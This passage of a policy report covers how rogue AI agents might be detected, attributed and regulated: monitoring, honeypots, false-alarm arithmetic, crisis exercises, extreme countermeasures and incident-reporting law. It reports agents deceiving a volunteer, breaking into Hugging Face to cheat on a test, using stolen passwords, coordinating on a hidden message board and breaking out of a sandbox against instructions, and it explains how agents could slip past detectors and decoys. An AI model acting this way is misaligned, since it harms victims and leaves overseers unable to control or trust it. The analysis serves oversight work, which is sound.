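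User reports depend on somebody watching the agent. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked whether analysts could instead find an agent through the traces it leaves on networks and in public records. They interviewed 14 security, intelligence and AI practitioners and identified 12 kinds of trace. What an outsider can see depends mostly on where the agent runs.

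| Where the agent runs | What an outsider can see | Who can see more |
|---|---|---|
| An organisation's own cloud account | Almost nothing, unless records leak | The organisation and the model's provider |
| Inside a software vendor's product | The vendor's general security record | The vendor |
| On a local computer, using a model in the cloud | In principle, connections to the model's provider | The computer's owner and the model's provider |
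| Entirely on the operator's own hardware | Close to nothing | The operator |

In an interview, a security director called watching traffic to model providers "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". Running a frontier model takes at least eight to 16 specialised chips, he said, so most agents send each step of their reasoning to one of a few large providers. These agents can disguise their behaviour, but they still have to connect to a provider.

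But millions of legitimate programs make the same connections. Bollinger and colleagues concede that volume alone is not a reliable signal and that an agent would stand out only through unusual scale or timing. They also write that analysts could monitor this traffic without privileged access, but elsewhere list it among the signals that require software on the agent's own machine. A company can monitor its own network and a model provider can monitor its customers, but an independent researcher can do neither. A regulator who relies on this method therefore depends on a provider's goodwill instead of the developer's, and the two are often the same company.

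Unusual spending is also hard to spot. By the study's estimate, a very active agent might produce five million tokens (fragments of text) a day, at a cost of about $75, which would go unnoticed in a large company's bill. If an agent ran its own copy of a model, the sudden jump in chip use would be easier to see. So would an account that started using services it had never used before. Only cloud providers and the companies that own the accounts are in a position to notice either sign.

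Security teams have tried for years to flag unusual behaviour automatically. "We never really succeeded at that," one engineer told researchers. Teams have had more success using human-written descriptions of known attacks, but these only help them find what somebody has seen before. They also don't normally record whether an attack involved AI, so there are few examples to build a detector from.

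The interviewees were more confident about judging what an agent produces. They suggested looking for work that goes far beyond the task, and for very sophisticated work towards a trivial aim. The July attack fits the second description very well, since the agents broke into a company to help them cheat on a test. Hugging Face could see that the attack was sophisticated but had no way to tell what it was for.

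Other proposed signs are weaker. Round-the-clock activity may point to an agent, but an agent can easily slow down to a human pace. A repaired flaw is also weak evidence, because criminals have long fixed the flaws they used to take over machines, to keep rivals out. The study suggests that a rogue agent would do the same, but wrongly describes this as having no direct human parallel. One software engineer thought it futile to tell agents from people by their technical traces, and recommended treating both as intruders. That is sensible for a company under attack, but it doesn't help a regulator determine whether a model has gone rogue.

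Bollinger and colleagues say their methods are untested because there was no confirmed case of the kind they had in mind when they wrote in June 2026. They want an international monitoring body that is independent of AI developers, and think philanthropists could fund it immediately. They expect it to supplement evidence from inside companies, since no one can use public sources to detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

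### Identifying agents and their operators

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. A website or investigator dealing with a misbehaving agent could use the identifier to look up information about the system, including whom to contact to shut it down. Parts of this now exist. Since 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has added a cryptographic signature to its requests, so a website can check that they come from OpenAI.

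Such a signature identifies well-behaved agents, but an agent that uses a stranger's password, as OpenAI's agent did in July, has no reason to sign anything. While most traffic is unsigned, a missing signature doesn't show that a visitor is a rogue agent. Websites could refuse all unsigned visitors, but that would also turn away people and harmless older software.

Identifiers would work better if the operator's network attached them and the agent could not remove them. In AISI's July incident, the volunteer maintainer would have known whom to contact if all traffic leaving the test machines had carried a label and Tor had been blocked. These measures would not have helped against an agent that had already moved to another machine.

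Customer checks try to identify who is using a provider's computing power. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed them in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), borrowing from the rules that require banks to verify their clients. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those training large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's AI order a year later.

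Both proposals were mainly about people who train powerful models. Training takes far more computing than running a finished model, so a threshold set for training would miss an escaped copy. Checking customers when they open an account also does little to detect an agent using a legitimate customer's existing account. The checks can still slow an agent down, as the search for an email account slowed Mythos 5 before it reached PyPI. Each obstacle also gives people a chance to notice the attempt, if services record failed registrations and share them.

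### Decoy servers

A decoy, or *honeypot*, is a computer that looks vulnerable but has no legitimate users, so its owner doesn't have to distinguish attackers from customers. In *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), Reworr and Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research adapted one to detect AI agents. They hid instructions in the text the server sent to visitors, which a language model might follow but an ordinary attack program would ignore. They also measured how quickly visitors replied, because a person would take longer than a model.

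Over about three months, the server recorded more than eight million hacking attempts, and the researchers identified eight that may have come from AI agents. The method can therefore run on the open internet at a tolerable cost, but the result doesn't establish that any of the eight came from a rogue agent, because an agent obeying a criminal would respond in the same way. Telling whether an attacker is a machine or a human is a separate task, which governments have begun to practise in crisis exercises.

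Decoys can detect rogue behaviour more directly inside a company, where the operator knows what it told its agents to do. A developer could leave false passwords in places that no assigned task requires an agent to visit, and any use of one would show that an agent had gone outside its limits. If Hugging Face had planted a few false credentials in the public dataset where OpenAI's agents found real ones, it might have had a warning before the agents reached its servers.

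An agent will escape detection if it never encounters a decoy or if it recognises the decoy as one. More capable models will probably get better at recognising decoys, as they have at recognising tests. Operators would also have to keep the locations of decoys out of anything a model might read in training.

### Copies that no provider hosts

Most of these methods fail against a model running on hardware that its controller owns or has stolen. It sends no requests to a model provider, so no provider can watch its traffic or read its reasoning. It has no cloud account or bill to check. Nothing forces it to carry an identifier, and it may have no user who would post a transcript. One engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that a local agent's traces look the same as those of a person using the same machine.

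Such a copy is likely to be noticed mainly when it acts on somebody else, for example by accessing a decoy system, attacking a company or leaving flawed code in a public project. A victim's report may then be the only outside record of the incident, but existing public incident databases do not require anyone to investigate the reports they receive. If the copy is on a hijacked server, the server's owner may also notice expensive chips doing unauthorised work.

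Rogue copies of open-weight models are harder to detect because anyone can download and run the weights. If a model's weights are secret, an unexplained copy outside the developer's servers is evidence of theft or escape. But thousands of private copies of an open-weight model are normal, so one more attracts no attention. The developer can't withdraw public weights either, so even after someone detects a rogue copy, somebody has to find the machine running it and disconnect it.

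People can also remove a public model's safety training. Bollinger and colleagues cite a study of 8,608 collections of modified models on Hugging Face, with 43.1 million downloads between them. Unmodified models complied with 19.2% of unsafe requests and modified ones with 80%. The study shows that many people run models without the safeguards the developer added. It measured compliance with harmful requests, which is misuse, so it doesn't show that modified models are more likely to act without being asked.

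Several of the study's interviewees were not very worried about local copies. They said that models running on computers costing less than $5,000 reasoned poorly, and one expected the rising price of memory to push more users towards large cloud providers. This is somewhat reassuring about hobbyists' computers, but not about an agent that takes over a company's server with eight or 16 suitable chips. It also depends on small models staying weak, which is a poor assumption for a monitoring system meant to last.

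### A hypothetical calculation of false alarms

Even a provider that can see everything has to find very few rogue sessions among a great many ordinary ones. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that a provider hosts 10 million agent sessions a day and that one in a million is truly rogue. Its detector catches 99% of rogue sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Each day it would produce:

- real alarms: 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10;
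- false alarms: 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000.

Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real, although the detector is very accurate by ordinary standards. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the provider needs more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts every day. Those people would also see so many false alarms that they might dismiss a real one.

The provider has better options than hiring 200 people. The table compares two of them, assuming for the second that the riskiest 1% of sessions contain half of the rogue ones.

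| Approach | Rogue sessions caught per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector on every session | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| A second, independent detector of equal quality checks every alarm | 9.8 | 10 | About 50% |
| One detector on the riskiest 1% of sessions | 5.0 | 100 | About 5% |

The second detector helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two language models reading the same log will often make the same mistakes. A better second check would use other evidence, such as a network record that the agent could not alter. Checking only risky sessions, such as those with access to passwords or with safeguards switched off, saves a lot of work but leaves half of the rogue sessions unwatched.

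Staff can also group alarms that share files, accounts or destinations. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents used one message board in July, so a team that grouped alarms this way could have opened one investigation instead of hundreds. Grouping would also give coordinated agents the top priority they should have.

The provider's response to an alarm should depend on how much evidence it has. Pausing 10,000 sessions for a few minutes would interrupt one session in 1,000 and do little lasting damage in most cases. Closing an account or ordering a public shutdown based on one alarm would be wrong about 999 times in 1,000.

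OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were already examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, according to a September Axios report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. These investigators don't know the rates that the hypothetical assumes. A provider can estimate its false alarms by checking a sample of alarms, but it can't find missed cases by sampling, because in this example the detector misses one rogue session every ten days among 100 million. It would have to stage rogue sessions and count how many its staff catch. The exercise should continue until somebody stops the session, because OpenAI's alarm on 27 June worked but the test went on anyway.

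## Crisis exercises on recognising a rogue AI

Governments also rehearse how they would respond to alarms, usually in a *tabletop exercise*. Officials debate what to do about an invented crisis, while the organisers note what they ask for and where they disagree. Nobody attacks or defends a real computer. The exercise provides good evidence of how officials reason and can reveal missing plans or information. It doesn't show how likely the crisis is, because the organisers made it up.

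AI companies are reportedly rehearsing for "the day after" a major AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack, which they expect within six to 12 months. Lawson (2026) complains in *The Day After 2* that the news media treat such scenarios as evidence of the threat itself, and that cyber policy has followed the same pattern for thirty years. He is right that a scenario is not evidence of a threat, but officials can still learn from it what to prepare, even if it never happens.

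### The "Robot Insurgency" exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes "Robot Insurgency", an exercise that RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, ran four times over two months from spring 2025. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, in which the heads of the main departments work out what to recommend to the president. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Each run lasted two hours, and the players did not have to prepare.

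| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

The former officials included deputy secretaries, but 33 of the 50 players were analysts, and the fourth run was the only one in which every player had government experience. The results are therefore better evidence of how well-informed people think about such a crisis than of how a real committee would behave.

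The scenario was set 12 to 18 months in the future. In the first turn, a cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries were reporting similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their motives.

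In the first turn, the players' preferred response depended on who they thought had attacked. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. A government can't easily mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time, so the players gave high priority to finding out quickly who was responsible.

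The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They settled on strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. They wanted to unplug the most vulnerable infrastructure but didn't know which it was, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors instead.

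The players said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive action, even if that action was disruptive.

In the second turn, players in every run wanted to attack the rogue AI but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They wished the government had already set up a back channel to China for such a crisis. In two runs, they argued about the public's role. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed.

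The exercise did not test whether officials could recognise a rogue AI. The organisers announced the answer at the start of the second turn, so no player had to work it out or defend it to a sceptic. Smith and colleagues suggest that future players might be able to analyse the attack and identify its source. A harder version would include false evidence and a Chinese denial that nobody could check.

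### Telling a rogue AI from a human attacker

In security investigations, *attribution* means establishing who is behind an attack. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which concerns state responsibility, divides it into three questions: whose system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. Answering one doesn't settle the others. In AISI's July incident, for example, the system was Anthropic's and AISI deployed it, but nobody had told it to deceive a volunteer.

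An investigation usually starts with the victim's own logs, which may show that the attacker is software. Hugging Face publicly blamed an AI agent five days after the break-in. But the logs rarely show whether a person is directing the software. One practitioner told Bollinger and colleagues that individual actions in AI-driven attacks had not yet looked very different from those in human-directed ones. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, in which AI agents carried out an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work by themselves. People had started the campaign, but a victim would have seen mostly the agents' activity.

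Odd behaviour might be a clue that an AI has gone rogue. Another of the study's interviewees expected the first rogue AIs to act strangely, perhaps by replaying patterns from their training data. He described an AI that had tried to submit fabricated research to a public software project, which no rational human attacker would do. But an agent with confusing instructions could do the same, and a state could imitate such behaviour to avoid blame.

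The next step is to find out who runs the agent. The victim has a record of the attack, and the operator has a record of the run that produced it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out that Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic and ask it to intervene. The paper proposes a protocol that would let a victim send details of an agent's activity to the responsible vendor, which would quickly trace them to a particular run. Agents would not have to reveal their operators otherwise. The protocol would be useful in a case like OpenAI's, but if a state ran a model on its own hardware, no independent vendor could answer the request.

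Investigators then have to compare what the agent did with what people told it to do. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes an OpenAI model that was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model spent about an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so that it could submit the results publicly on GitHub. Investigators with both the instruction and the log can see that the model disobeyed, but if they saw only the GitHub submission, they might assume that an employee had asked for it.

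The table lists the evidence that would help most in each case. It is an inference from these incidents, not an established forensic standard.

| Who is behind the attack | Useful evidence | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| A state | Orders to the people running the agent; links to earlier operations | The state itself; foreign intelligence agencies |
| A criminal | Instructions to attack; ransom demands; payments | The model's provider; the police; banks and cryptocurrency exchanges |
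| A careless operator | Vague limits; disabled safeguards; alarms that staff ignored | The operator; sometimes the provider |
| An AI acting alone | A complete record in which neither the operator nor an outsider directs the attack | The operator; sometimes the provider |

An AI acting alone is the hardest of these to prove, because investigators have to show that nobody gave an order, and a single missing log could have contained one. Finding that an AI acted alone also does not rule out carelessness, as in OpenAI's case.

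*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* uses a standard from international criminal law, under which commanders are responsible if they knew, or ought to have known, what the system was likely to do and did not take reasonable steps to stop anyone using it unlawfully. This is sensible for assigning blame afterwards. But during a crisis, a president considering retaliation needs to know whether a government ordered an attack or negligently allowed it, and the standard puts both in the same category.

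Governments also have reasons to lie about whether an AI has gone rogue. A government that ordered an attack could claim that its AI had gone rogue, and one that had lost control of an AI might be too embarrassed to admit it. If the government holds the only records, outsiders can't easily disprove either story. A government that is telling the truth could make its account more believable by letting foreign investigators read the records.

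How long it takes to recognise a rogue AI depends mostly on who has the evidence. AISI was running the agent itself, so its staff could start reading the agent's records within minutes of the alert. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI took nine days to link it to its own agents, even though both companies were willing to talk, and longer still to explain why the agents did it. RAND's scenario, in which the government gets a firm answer in a week about agents that nobody controls, is therefore optimistic. Officials should expect to make their first decisions without knowing who or what is attacking.

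### Deciding that an emergency has begun

Three months before the Robot Insurgency results came out, RAND published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study of how governments and companies could prepare for an AI that people can't control. The study found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for starting an emergency response. Detection relied on tests before release and the developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking.

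To improve detection, Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for recognising it. They also recommend that developers and researchers standardise tests and make them more reliable, and that governments improve information sharing, including about who has large amounts of computing power. For escalation, they want developers to write down when staff must raise an alarm and with whom, then practise the procedure. They want governments to set up channels for employees to report concerns safely, and to consider making companies report incidents. They also want containment measures ready in advance, because such measures may fail once an AI controls significant resources.

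The written escalation procedure probably requires the fewest resources of these, and it would have been the most useful to OpenAI's on-call staff when they found the agents' message board in June.

Governments also need agreed rules for recognising a rogue AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members responding to criminals who were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks. Without agreed thresholds, the players spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks, and their government had funded that developer. The scenario involved misuse by people, and the debate would presumably have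 taken longer if the players had been unsure whether any human was responsible.

In April and June 2025, IST, the think tank behind the 0-to-5 warning scale, ran its own exercises on a loss of control at a frontier developer. It concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do. In August 2026, it rated the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents at Level 2 on the scale.

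IST found three indicators in AISI's most serious case: deception, manipulation and unauthorised acquisition of resources. Three indicators in a single case meet one of the conditions for Level 4, so IST's Level 2 rating implies that one condition is not enough. IST published the rating 16 days after OpenAI admitted its role, which is far too slow for a crisis. A government that adopted the scale would need staff who could apply it within hours.

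*When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes eight criteria for officials to apply in sequence, and argues that escalation must come early enough for countries to contain an incident together. Escalating that early conflicts with waiting for reliable attribution. Governments could avoid the conflict by setting separate thresholds for warning other countries and for retaliating. An unknown agent spreading across several countries' networks would justify a warning, whoever was behind it.

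### The cost of a wrong identification

A government that mistook rogue AI agents for a Chinese attack might prepare for war with a country whose help it needed, while the agents kept spreading. If it mistook a Chinese attack for a rogue AI, it might share details of its defences with the attacker. A government that wrongly concluded it faced a catastrophic rogue AI might also consider measures that would be disastrous if used against any other opponent.

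Another RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), examines three such measures that the United States might be able to carry out alone, quickly and worldwide. Vermeer assumes that officials have already established that the AI is spreading across the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat, so he treats the attribution problem as already solved.

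One option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the resulting *electromagnetic pulse* damages electronics on the ground. At its peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a pulse would induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, which could destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field inside to a tenth, and large data centres may be similarly well shielded. Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

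(0.1 × 150,000,000) ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions.

This would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. The pulses could also cripple the power grids that people would need to fight the AI.

Shutting down the internet would be less violent but still enormously harmful, since finance, public safety and much else depend on it. Vermeer suggests that the easiest target may be the domain name system, which converts website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations, nine of them based in the United States, run its 13 root servers. But many other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would probably still work for about a day after the root servers were shut down. A capable AI could also use numerical addresses directly.

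Governments could instead cut the internet's physical connections. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest internet exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but an AI might still communicate through satellites and private networks. Any shutdown would at best contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from each infected machine and organise this without the internet.

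The last option is to release specialised AI against the rogue one. Some programs, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would find the rogue AI and delete it. The hunter could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power. But tight human control might prevent the hunter from winning, and a hunter with enough independence to win might itself escape control. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, though they remain highly speculative.

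He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that even a combination might fail. This makes prevention and advance planning with other countries more important. He excluded local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, so his conclusion doesn't apply to smaller incidents. OpenAI and AISI stopped their agents by ordinary means. Companies are building emergency shutdown mechanisms, but Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

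If a government mistook a state's use of AI for a rogue AI, responding with an electromagnetic pulse could turn a cyberattack into a nuclear war. An internet shutdown would add to the damage from the attack, and counter-AI would put self-spreading software on the world's computers to search for a rogue AI that didn't exist. Isolating a data centre by mistake would do far less harm, and its owner could reconnect it the next day. A government can therefore reasonably isolate a data centre on suspicion, but it should not consider the three extreme measures without very strong evidence that the attacker is a rogue AI, and even then they would probably not work.

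## Legal powers that would bring incidents to light

In the real incidents, most of the evidence that victims and officials lacked was in a company's logs. A company may refuse to show its logs to a government unless a law compels it. At the start of December 2026, American officials had few powers to compel disclosure. California could require reports of a narrow class of incidents, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could demand documents under consumer law. The EU's powers were broader. In the United States, on-site inspection, licensed auditors for frontier developers and emergency shutdown orders had only been proposed, in bills and recommendations.

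### Duties to report

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January. Governor Hochul's office has said that developers will have 72 hours to report incidents, and that the state will set up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services.

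The EU's AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines for these reports: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

| Measure and status | Who receives the report | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Cal OES | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | $1 million per violation |
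| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | New York State | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and Code (in force; the Code is voluntary) | The European Commission's AI Office | 2 to 15 days | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Under Secretary of Commerce | 72 hours; 24 hours to the police if life is at risk | $1 million per violation per day |
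| H.R. 9917 (bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | 15 days | $2 million per day |

Under SB 53, a developer's incident report has to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the model was in internal use, according to the text at Counsel Stack. Later corrections are optional. An official with only this information would know that something had gone wrong but could not work out why. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, a legal institute's analysis published with proposed amendments to SB 53, points out that the law doesn't let Cal OES demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report.

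Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. This is useful because outsiders sometimes notice incidents first, as GitHub users did in AISI's case. But Cal OES must review developers' reports, while reviewing the public's is optional.

The EU's reporting duty has already produced evidence, though not reliably. OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack on Hugging Face. According to LawAI, OpenAI didn't report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

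LawAI blames unclear law for at least part of this. The AI Act counts serious harm to property as a serious incident, but lawyers usually take "property" to mean physical objects, which the agents didn't damage. The Commission's guidelines also include serious cybersecurity breaches, but aren't binding on companies or courts.

Another House bill would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Officials could use these reports to identify which models to watch before anything happens, but they would not learn from them what an agent had done.

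In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. It did so without waiting for Congress, which has not set a penalty for failing to comply.

The same month, three federal agencies published guidance that covers "near-misses" as well as incidents. The agencies ask developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what their agents did and find the root cause. Companies that followed the guidance would give investigators far more information than SB 53 requires, but it is voluntary, so those with something to hide can ignore it.

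### Is 15 days too slow?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and were on them for about two days. The table shows when a report would have been due if the law had treated any of three moments in that case as reportable.

| What OpenAI's staff knew | Due under a 72-hour rule | Due under a 15-day rule |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June: agents are using a hidden message board | 30 June | 12 July |
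| 5 July: agents have taken control of Artifactory | 8 July | 20 July |
| 20 July: OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 23 July | 4 August |

If either of the first two events had counted as a reportable incident, officials would have received a report before the break-in under the 72-hour rule. Under the 15-day rule, OpenAI could have waited until after the break-in to report, whichever event counted. But neither early event clearly meets the definitions in SB 53 or H.R. 9917, so a shorter deadline would have achieved little without a broader definition.

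The argument for a longer deadline is that staff need the first days to stop the agents, and that early explanations are often wrong. Anthropic, for example, withdrew its own explanation after two months. Regulators can largely avoid these problems by asking for a brief notice first and a full account later, as the EU's Code does.

A reporting deadline doesn't help with incidents that nobody has noticed, because it runs only from when the company finds out. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a roughly two-month delay, but most of that time had passed before Anthropic knew, so even a 24-hour deadline would barely have shortened it. LawAI wants California to require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a company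 can't avoid its duty by not looking.

### Does reporting discourage candour?

A frank report may record what failed, when engineers knew about it and which safeguards were missing. Hoefer warns that such a report is as useful to someone suing or prosecuting the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A company's lawyers might therefore advise it to write as little as possible, or to investigate less thoroughly.

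Existing and proposed laws offer some protection to companies that report. Reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, and H.R. 9917 would similarly exempt non-public information. The bill would also count voluntary disclosure in a company's favour when the Secretary sets a penalty, and would forgive minor violations that the company corrects within 30 days. Under the EU's Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests going further with a "safe harbour" like the one in aviation, which would protect companies from sanctions if they report.

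A safe harbour could let a careless company gain immunity just by filing a report. A narrower version would stop the authorities from using the report itself as evidence, but let them punish the conduct if they can prove it in other ways. It would be most useful for near-misses, which a company can usually keep secret. A company whose agents have attacked somebody else has less to gain from silence, since the victim may disclose the attack.

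Secrecy also limits what other developers and the public can learn from incidents. SB 53 lets Cal OES share reports with the federal government and state agencies, but not with other developers that may have the same flaw. The public gets an annual summary without names, with the first due from 1 January 2027. LawAI proposes letting the state send confidential warnings to other developers, which seems a clear improvement.

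### Powers to investigate

The most important US investigation so far relies on the FTC's power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which is much older than frontier AI. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

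This power doesn't depend on how much computing went into a model or whether the model has gone on sale. The FTC could obtain internal emails about an ignored alarm, which no incident report would contain. But it has to connect what it finds to consumers, for instance by showing that a company misled customers about its safeguards. That connection is harder to show when an agent attacks another business during a private test. The inquiry also began after companies had disclosed their incidents, so it is better suited to explaining known incidents than to discovering new ones.

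LawAI thinks the government could arguably prosecute companies under the federal hacking law, which would give prosecutors other ways to compel evidence. The courts would first have to settle difficult questions about intent and corporate responsibility.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models by demanding documents, testing models and requiring providers to restrict or withdraw them. Testing could help establish whether a model tends to repeat what it did in an incident, though the Commission would need the original instructions and tools to recreate the conditions.

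H.R. 9917, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security subpoena documents and testimony and investigate inside and outside the United States. A company that received a shutdown order would also have to preserve the model's weights and its *telemetry* (records of its operation, such as logs of its actions). Investigators could then rerun the model and compare its behaviour with those records.

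The bill ties some of these powers to the wrong event. The duty to preserve evidence starts only when the Secretary issues an order, which may be weeks after the incident. Evidence can be lost before then. OpenAI erased the agents' first message board on 5 July simply by rebuilding Artifactory. The bill's on-site inspections are also meant to check that the company has obeyed the order, not to find out what caused the incident. It would be much more useful to an investigator if California followed LawAI's recommendation to make developers preserve evidence of every reportable incident for five years and let Cal OES bring in outside experts to examine the systems involved.

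### The Midas Project's complaint

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company can therefore break the law by violating its own framework, even if no incident occurs.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of doing this when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as "High". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required any model with that rating to have safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception and sabotage, and that the company had released this one without those safeguards.

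Fortune reported that OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. The company said it had meant the safeguards to apply only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods, and that it had concluded from tests and its internal experts' judgment that this one could not. It said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

To decide who was right, an enforcer would have to interpret a sentence OpenAI wrote, then examine the tests behind the company's judgement about autonomy. The framework is public, but OpenAI holds the full test results. Cal OES has no power under SB 53 to demand them, so the state's Attorney General would have to use general investigative powers. According to the law firm O'Melveny, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is one ten-thousandth of the $10 billion in spending that defines the FRONTIER Act's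 highest tier of developers.

The case also shows why a company might prefer a vague framework, since a precise promise is easier to break. California's government wants to remove this advantage. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), an 18 November announcement from the Governor of California, recommends that the state set mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary of Commerce set minimum requirements for frameworks.

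### Licensed auditors

The FRONTIER Act, also in the US House of Representatives, would require two kinds of outside check. Every large developer would have to hire an independent auditor once a year to check whether it was following its own framework, which is the issue in the Midas complaint. The largest developers would also have to hire a government-licensed *independent verification organisation* to judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards were good enough.

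These organisations would fix several weaknesses of METR's voluntary inspections. A developer could not withdraw, and would have to provide unredacted records and access to staff and systems. At least every six months, the assessor would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit the government's copy. The assessor would have to report within seven days if it decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, and refer any imminent catastrophic risk it found to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Assessors would examine internal use and how well a company monitors risk, so they could have asked OpenAI which of its test runs nobody was monitoring.

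The main weakness is that developers would choose and pay their assessors. An assessor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. The bill would require conflict-of-interest rules and let the government revoke an assessor's licence, but it would also shield licensed assessors from almost all lawsuits. A regulator could reduce the problem by assigning assessors to companies.

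The assessments would also take time to begin. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an assessor. Even if Congress passed the bill in early 2027, the first report might not arrive until the second half of 2028.

California Governor Gavin Newsom has signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. His November recommendations would make independent testing compulsory throughout a model's training, development and deployment.

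### Employees who report

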